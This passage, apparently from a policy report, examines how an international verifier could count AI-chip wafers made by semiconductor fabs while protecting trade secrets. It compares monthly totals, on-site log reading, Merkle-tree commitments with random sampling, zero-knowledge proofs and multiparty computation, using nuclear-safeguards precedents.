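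China's Data Security Law of 2021 prohibits organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. China also requires a security review before companies export what it classes as "important data". It is unclear whether an international inspectorate would count as a law-enforcement body, but China could probably class exposure logs from advanced fabs as important data. The government whose declaration the verifier is checking would then decide whether the logs could leave the country. China would have to give its approval when it joined the agreement, because case-by-case approval would let it block inconvenient requests.

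Stock-exchange rules generally stop listed companies from giving price-sensitive information to some investors before others. A verifier isn't an investor, but its staff would see changes in output before investors did, so the agreement should ban them from trading in chip companies' shares. The verifier could receive records promptly but publish nothing until the company has reported its results.

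### Which objections remain

| Objection | Verifier's reply | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts forbid disclosure | National law can require it | Little, once the law is in force |
| Competitors would learn the process | Routine counting doesn't need dose, focus or overlay corrections | A dispute might require them |
| Competitors would learn customers' plans | Codes can replace names | The verifier still learns how many AI chips each customer orders |
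| Investors could trade on the data | A trading ban and delayed publication | A leak would be hard to trace |
| A new device could stop production | Use a passive tap and test it on one scanner first | Some risk during installation |
| The verifier would keep asking for more | The agreement fixes the list of fields, and changes need consent | A powerful government could still apply pressure, as in 2021 |
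| A rival government would get the data | International staff, with detailed records kept in the country | The parties have to trust the staff |

The objection about customers' plans is the hardest to answer. Under a cap on AI chips, the verifier has to learn how many AI wafers a fab makes, and if the fab makes accelerators for only one company, that number is also the size of that company's order. Nvidia and its competitors would have to accept that an outside body could see their production increasing months before a launch.

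Codes work better for other products, but not perfectly. To confirm that a coded mask set belongs to a phone processor, the verifier needs to examine a sample wafer, and a laboratory that can identify the type of chip may well recognise the model too. The verifier could have the laboratory report only whether the die is an AI chip, but this wouldn't stop the laboratory itself from learning the model.

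Sharing records with rival governments would be nearly as difficult. If Chinese inspectors had access to TSMC's records, or American inspectors to SMIC's, each side would suspect the other of collecting industrial intelligence. An international inspection staff would reduce that suspicion, though a government could still recruit one of its members.

### The smallest useful set of fields

For each wafer pass, a verifier could manage with five fields:

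- the scanner's serial number
- the date
- a coded wafer identifier that stays the same throughout production
- a code for the reticle and the image on it
- whether the scanner completed the exposure

Each scanner would also report its light-source pulse total once a month.

These fields let the verifier group the reticles that print the same wafers, follow each wafer to its last lithography layer, and count finished wafers for each coded product. Customer names and data on dose, focus, illumination and overlay stay in the fab. The field layout can stay there too, because the verifier can count the dies on the sample wafers. The verifier would still need wafer test results to estimate the number of working chips.

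A fab might propose leaving out the wafer codes and reporting only daily totals for each reticle. If all 70 reticles in a set printed about 20,000 wafers a month, the fab probably finished about that many. But this seems to give up too much, because the verifier would have to take the fab's word for which reticles belong together, and an inspector who found an unfinished wafer couldn't look up its history.

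The small set leaves out alignment data and dose errors, which would help the verifier spot replayed records, and dose and scan settings, which would help it recognize innocent reasons for a high pulse count. Inspectors would need the right to examine the omitted data at the fab when the totals don't match.

The small set would also let the verifier calculate the rework rate for every layer, because a repeated reticle code on the same wafer usually means rework. Leaving out the repeats would hide this rate, but the listed passes would then no longer match the pulse total.

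Pulse totals can also reveal doses. On an EUV scanner, a layer with a higher dose generally takes more pulses. If the scanner reported its pulse total every day and printed 15 layers in changing proportions, 90 daily totals would give the verifier 90 equations for 15 unknowns, more than enough to estimate the pulses each layer needs. With monthly totals, collecting 15 equations from one scanner would take 15 months, although combining totals from several similar scanners would be faster.

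## Reporting scanner use without exposing trade secrets

A fab can let a verifier check its declaration without handing over its whole log. It can report only totals, let inspectors read the details on site, or use cryptography to prove facts about records that stay sealed. Hiding more of the log leaves the verifier less to compare with real wafers, so a workable scheme would probably combine several of these methods.

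### Monthly totals by scanner class

The simplest report gives one monthly total of passes for each class of scanner. If Fab F's 12 immersion scanners each made 3,000 passes a day, the total for 30 days would be 1.08 million. At 54 immersion passes per wafer, that is 20,000 finished wafers. The fab would not have to disclose its reticles, customers, process settings or daily changes in demand.

The total doesn't separate accelerators from phone processors, and the verifier can check it only against other totals, such as pulse counts or ASML's figures. The total also hides little if a class contains only one scanner. Fabs would probably object least to this method, since some foundries already publish similar figures.

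### Coarse categories and delayed release

A fab could divide its total into broad categories, such as AI accelerators, other logic and memory, and round each one. SK Hynix reportedly divided its inventories into broad categories in 2021. The verifier would learn roughly how many AI wafers the fab made, but not for which customers, and would have to trust the fab's sorting. Rounding also makes it possible to hide chips. If the fab rounds to the nearest 1,000 wafers, a report of 10,000 could mean anything from 9,500 to 10,500. At the earlier figure of 38 good dies per wafer, that range covers about 38,000 dies.

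Delaying reports by six months would usually keep the launch of a new accelerator secret, because scanner logs would reveal the chip about five months before it goes on sale. But a fab that diverted 67,000 good dies a month, as in the earlier example, would have diverted about 400,000 before the verifier saw the first month's figures, enough for roughly 180,000 two-die accelerators.

### Reading logs inside the fab

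Inspectors could read the full log, including doses and reticle identifiers, in a room at the fab and leave with only agreed results, such as a wafer count and a list of mismatches.

Nuclear inspectors already work this way in some cases. A country can have the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) examine sensitive design information on the country's premises instead of sending it to Vienna. It can also ask for a special accounting area, called a "black box", around a commercially sensitive part of a plant. Routine inspections normally exclude this area.

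*Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) describes an arrangement under which operators of uranium enrichment plants also admit inspectors to the centrifuge halls within two hours, sometimes with no prior announcement. The countries and inspectorates involved took two and a half years to agree on it.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace verification technology that isn't ready, which is the main attraction of reading logs on site. But Fab F makes 1,440 lot records a day (36,000 passes in lots of 25), or 129,600 in a 90-day quarter. At ten seconds each, reading them all would take 360 hours. Inspectors would need software, which would run on a computer that the fab supplies, and the fab might load a false database before they arrive. Afterwards they would have nothing to recheck or to show another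 government. They could reduce this problem by leaving a sealed copy at the fab and taking away its hash. Reading logs on site also doesn't fully protect trade secrets, because an inspector could remember details such as a dose of 45 mJ/cm².

A sealed computer could read the logs instead. For data centres, Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides physically secure, though these still have to be built. Scher and Thiergart say that mutually trusted infrastructure for rerunning AI workloads would be hard to build. Reading scanner logs would take much less computing power than rerunning those workloads. At 48 megabytes a day per scanner, Fab F's exposure logs come to about 210 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. The two sides would still have to trust the computer's chips and its enclosure.

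### Sealing every record and opening a random sample

A fab can also commit to all its records without showing them, then open a few that it didn't choose. At Fab F this would work as follows:

1. When a lot leaves a scanner, the fab hashes each field of the record with its own secret random number, then combines these hashes into one digest for the record.
2. At the end of the day, the fab hashes the 1,440 digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, remains. It sends the root to the verifier.
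3. The verifier picks records at random from days whose roots it already holds.
4. For each pick, the fab supplies the requested fields and their random numbers, plus the neighbouring hashes that the verifier needs to recompute the root.
5. Inspectors compare the opened record with the wafers, the track's log or the test results.

The structure in step 2 is a Merkle tree. With up to 2,048 records a day, the fab has to supply only 11 hashes to connect a record to the day's root. If the fab changed any field after sending the root, the recomputed root would not match the one it sent.

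Hashing the fields separately lets the fab reveal part of a record, such as the wafer and reticle codes, while keeping the dose sealed. If a dispute later required the dose, the fab could reveal that too, and the verifier would know that the value had not changed since the day of the exposure. Without the random numbers in the hashes, someone could find a sealed dose with about 600 guesses, assuming it was between 20 and 80 mJ/cm² and recorded in steps of 0.1.

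Neither the fab nor the verifier should control alone which records are opened. A fab that could predict the selection would make sure those records were true, while a verifier that could choose freely could keep opening records of one customer's new product. Each side can instead submit a sealed random number. They then open both numbers and use the sum to select the records.

Suppose a share f of the records is false. A random pick is true with probability 1 − f, and n independent picks are all true with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of picking at least one false record is therefore

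P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 1% and n = 298, (0.99)²⁹⁸ is 0.05004, so P is 94.996%, or 95% after rounding. The formula applies when the verifier can pick the same record twice. If the verifier never repeats a pick, opening 298 of Fab F's 129,600 records gives a P of 95.01%.

The required sample depends much more on f than on the size of the fab. The last column of the table assumes the fab has put a false product name on every immersion record for the wafers it is hiding.

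| Share of false records | Openings for a 95% chance | Falsely labelled wafers a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 6,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 298 | 600 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 60 |

A fab is less likely to be caught if it falsifies fewer entries. To make 600 finished wafers look like scrap, it might alter only the final lithography record of 24 lots. The verifier would then have to open more than 15,000 of the 129,600 records to have a 95% chance of finding a false one. If the fab has to keep final-layer records in a separate tree, the 24 false records are among only 2,400, and opening about 280 gives the same chance.

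Opening a false record helps only if comparing it with wafers and other logs exposes it. Boyer and colleagues assume in one of their calculations that measuring a falsified item always reveals the falsification. If the comparison exposes only half of the false records, f is effectively halved, and the verifier needs to open 598 records instead of 298. Honest mistakes can also look like cheating. If 0.1% of an honest fab's records contain a typing error or a misread barcode, there is a 26% chance that 298 openings include at least one. The verifier should respond to one bad record by opening more from the same scanner and period, not treat it as proof of cheating.

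The cryptography takes little computing time. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a prototype that takes 0.16 seconds to commit to a record, 0.59 seconds to prepare an opening and 0.08 seconds to check it. At those speeds, one computer could commit to a year of Fab F's records in about 23 hours and prepare 298 openings in three minutes. The inspectors' work would take longer, about 100 hours for 298 comparisons at 20 minutes each.

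### The IAEA's mailbox and other precedents

The IAEA has used a similar method. Boyer and colleagues explain that by 2006, some nuclear plants, such as fuel-fabrication plants, had been making "mailbox" declarations for about two decades. Each day, the operator enters the plant's receipts, production and shipments into a tamper-resistant computer. Inspectors arrive at random times, open the mailbox and check that day's entries against the actual material. The operator therefore has to declare before knowing whether inspectors will come.

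The operator agrees to hold material for a set period so that it is still there when inspectors arrive. For a mid-sized enrichment plant, Boyer and colleagues calculated that six inspections a year would require holding uranium cylinders for 32 days, while 18 would require only 11. They favoured 10 to 14 inspections a year as tolerable for both sides. A fab takes about 90 days to make a wafer, so inspectors visiting monthly would find most of the wafers from recent records still inside. For the last few layers, the fab would have to delay some shipments or set sample wafers aside.

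Cryptographic versions are less developed. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, propose one for North Korea, which might fear that a full list of its nuclear sites would serve as a target list. North Korea would commit to the whole list at the start and open the entries one by one as talks progressed. This scheme exists only on paper. Perry and Zhukov's system for tracking nuclear warheads is working software, and its developers demonstrated a proof of concept to the US State Department in 2023, but the test data and treaty rules are notional.

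Rival states may also distrust each other's hash functions. Perry and Zhukov's software runs both an American and a Russian one on every input and joins the outputs, so a cheater would have to break both to swap one record for another. A scheme that included Chinese fabs could add a Chinese function in the same way. But joining the outputs protects secrecy less well, because a weakness in either function might leak the input. A fab worried about its recipes would need the more elaborate combinations that Philippe and colleagues suggest, which keep each security property if at least one of the functions has it.

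### Records that were never made

Sampling can't find lots that the fab didn't record. If Fab F exposes 40 lots without recording them, every record under its roots may still be true. Then f is zero, and so is the chance of detection, even if the verifier opens all 129,600 records. Baker and colleagues' framework for AI computing similarly has one part for checking declared uses and a separate part for looking for undeclared ones.

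Boyer and colleagues faced this problem with uranium. An operator could attach undeclared cylinders to an enrichment plant and never enter them in the mailbox. They proposed random inspections, with cameras to catch anyone removing cylinders before the inspectors reached them. If the operator needs the cylinders attached for T days out of a possible T₀, then r inspections find them with probability

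P = 1 − (1 − T/T₀)ʳ

This is the sampling formula with days in place of records. In the example, T is 19 days and T₀ is 351, so 13 inspections give slightly more than a 50% chance, and a 95% chance would take 54 inspections.

Random visits would rarely catch a hidden lot, because it can pass through an immersion scanner in under six minutes. A counter that runs all the time is better suited to detecting one. The simplest use is to compare its total with the committed records, but small omissions can be hard to distinguish from overhead. If Fab F hides 1,000 wafers in a quarter, their 54,000 passes add about 2.2 billion pulses, or 1.7%, to a declared total of about 133 billion. Calibration or partial fields could easily explain that difference.

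The verifier can detect smaller omissions if the fab also has to commit to its idle time. Philippe and colleagues apply the same idea to locations. They divide a map of North Korea into 151,200 grid points and have the state commit to a sealed entry for each, recording either a site or the absence of one, even though analysts expect only 100 to 200 sites. If another government suspects a location, it can ask whether the state listed a site there, and an inspection would follow if the answer is no.

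A fab could do the same with scanner time. If Fab F divided the time on each of its 12 scanners into five-minute slots, it would commit to 311,040 slots a quarter, each marked as production, test, calibration, repair or idle. Each wafer makes 54 passes, so to hide 1,000 wafers the fab would have to expose 2,160 lots of 25 wafers during falsely marked slots. Those lots would fill at least 0.7% of all slots, so opening about 430 slots at random would give a 95% chance of finding a false one. The verifier would compare each opened slot with readings from an independent pulse sensor, which should record almost no pulses during an idle slot and about a million during the exposure of a lot.

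The sensor could keep its readings sealed except for those in the opened slots, so the verifier wouldn't learn how busy each scanner was throughout the day. Fixed slots also hide the number of lots, which a separate digest for each lot would reveal. A slot marked as calibration is harder to check from its total alone, though the timing of the laser's bursts would help. None of this covers a scanner without a sensor or a machine the fab never declared.

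### Proving a total without opening the records

Zero-knowledge proofs would let a fab show that a statement about its sealed records is true without opening any of them. The parties agree on the statement, for example that the records under a quarter's 90 roots contain 10,000 finished accelerator wafers, none counted twice. A programmer turns the statement into a long list of simple equations, called constraints, that all hold only if it is true. The fab's computer fills in the secret records and produces a short proof, which the verifier's computer checks using the roots.

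In its statement, a fab could prove that it made no more accelerator wafers than its limit allows, without disclosing how many it made. The verifier would learn that the fab had complied but not the size of the customer's order. This is the best available answer to the objection that counting AI wafers exposes the sales plans of companies such as Nvidia.

In Perry and Zhukov's system, each warhead has a "passport" with an entry for every event, such as a move or a repair. With each new entry, the owner sends a commitment and a proof that the entry follows from the previous one under the treaty's rules, such as the rule that a warhead can't change location without a transport event. A fab's rules could require that a wafer receive layer 11 before layer 12, and that the pulse counter never go down.

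Operations don't always follow the rules. In one of Perry and Zhukov's scenarios, a blizzard delays a train carrying a warhead past the permitted travel time. The owner can't prove that it followed the rule, so it marks the entry as an exception and reveals the explanation. A fab's rules would have to cover rework from the start, because if 2% of Fab F's lot records counted as exceptions, it would have to give the verifier about 10,500 explanations a year.

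The biggest weakness is that a valid proof can rest on false records. Perry and Zhukov argue that the American and Russian warhead databases are probably accurate, because a state that kept a second, false set could lose track of its weapons. The argument is weaker for a fab, which might lose some wafers by confusing two sets of records but could accept that loss to hide an accelerator line. The fab therefore still has to open randomly chosen records so that they can be compared with physical evidence.

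Those openings reveal part of what the proof hides. Suppose the verifier knows that Fab F finished 60,000 wafers and opens the product field of 298 random records. If 10,000 of the wafers are accelerators and all products need the same number of passes, about 50 of the opened records will be for accelerators. The verifier could then estimate the secret total with a standard error of about 1,300 wafers. Opened fields can also allow the verifier to infer sealed ones. Perry and Zhukov show that a challenger who sees a warhead's location and latest operation can sometimes deduce where it was before. A fab therefore couldn't have both strong checks on its product labels and strong secrecy about its product mix.

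The proof software needs checking too, because a mistake in the constraints could let a false statement pass. Perry and Zhukov's proofs also depend on shared parameters generated during setup. Anyone who kept the secret numbers behind those parameters could forge proofs, so the parties should generate the parameters jointly, using a method that stays secure if at least one party destroys its share of the secret numbers.

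### What the proofs would cost

Fab F makes about 526,000 lot records a year, or one a minute. Perry and Zhukov's prototype took about 33 minutes to generate a proof for one entry, after more than four minutes of preparation, on a rented machine with 64 gigabytes of memory. If a proof for a lot record took as long, the fab would need 38 such machines running all year. At an assumed $1 per machine-hour, they would cost about $330,000 a year, or $1.35 per finished wafer. Each proof takes about 23 milliseconds to check, so the verifier could check a year's proofs in under three and a half hours.

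The fab must prove the yearly total separately. Perry and Zhukov cite about 826,000 constraints for proving that one record belongs to a tree built with the American hash function SHA-256. With Poseidon, a hash function designed for such proofs, the figure is 4,050. The warhead proofs have about 23 million constraints each. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of constraints, one machine would need about 14 months to cover all 526,000 records with SHA-256, but only about 50 hours with Poseidon. The fab would also have to split the work into batches that fit in memory, seal each subtotal and prove that the subtotals add up, which would add some time.

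These estimates are rough, since the record for a lot with 25 wafer codes could need more constraints than a warhead entry. But even if they are ten times too low, the per-record proofs would cost under $15 per wafer, compared with the $20,000 price Epoch assumes for a 3 nm wafer, so the computing costs are realistic. The bigger expense would probably be writing rules that cover split lots, broken wafers and every change to the process, and having both sides check the code.

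### Adding up the totals of several fabs

If a limit applies to a whole country or company, the verifier may not need each fab's total. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a sum without revealing what each one contributed. In a hypothetical example, each fab splits its number into random shares and gives one share to each of three independent holders. Everyone keeps only the last five digits of any sum.

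| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab A | 37,200 | 81,500 | 91,300 | 10,000 |
| Fab B | 52,400 | 18,900 | 34,700 | 6,000 |
| Fab C | 70,100 | 66,600 | 67,300 | 4,000 |
| Sum | 59,700 | 67,000 | 93,300 | 20,000 |

Each holder adds up the shares in its column and publishes only the sum. The three sums add up to 220,000, and the last five digits give the true total of 20,000 wafers. A single holder's shares look like random numbers, so all three would have to cooperate to work out one fab's figure. With a more complex calculation, the parties could learn whether the total was under the limit without learning the total itself.

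A fab could still enter a false number, so it would need to prove that its shares add up to the total in its committed records. Two of the three fabs could also work together to subtract their numbers from the published sum and find the third's. This is a serious problem for AI chips, because probably only two or three plants support the TSMC process that most of them use, and a sum over so few plants does little to hide each plant's number. If the total exceeded the limit, the verifier wouldn't know which fab to inspect.

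Joint computation and zero-knowledge proofs are both in commercial use. Perry and Zhukov point to Zcash, a cryptocurrency, as evidence that both methods work on a large scale. But their own system is for two countries, and extending it to several is future work.

### Matching methods to objections

The table takes the main objections that a fab or its customers might raise and pairs each with the method that answers it best.

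| Objection | Method | What the verifier could still learn | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors would learn the process | Sealed records with dose and focus left closed | Settings, if a dispute requires them | Prototype for warheads |
| Customers' plans would leak | Proof that output is within the limit | The approximate product mix, from random openings | Prototype for warheads; cryptocurrency |
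| Investors could trade on the data | Digests now, figures after a delay | Old figures | Digests proposed for arms control |
| A rival government would get the data | Reading on site, or a sealed computer | Whatever the inspectors remember | On-site reading in nuclear inspections; sealed computer proposed |
| One fab's output would be visible | Joint computation | The combined total | Cryptocurrency |
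| The verifier would keep asking for more | Monthly totals with a fixed list of fields | Total output | Some foundries publish similar figures |

None of these methods removes the worry that a new device could stop production. The fab can calculate digests and proofs on computers away from the scanners, but each light source still needs a pulse sensor.

Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. An agreement on chips could likewise begin with monthly totals, on-site reading and sealed records, and add proofs once both sides had tested the software. The sealed records should start on the first day, even if the parties haven't agreed when to open them, because the fab can't create a daily root for a day that has passed. Each root takes up 32 bytes and reveals nothing about the wafers.
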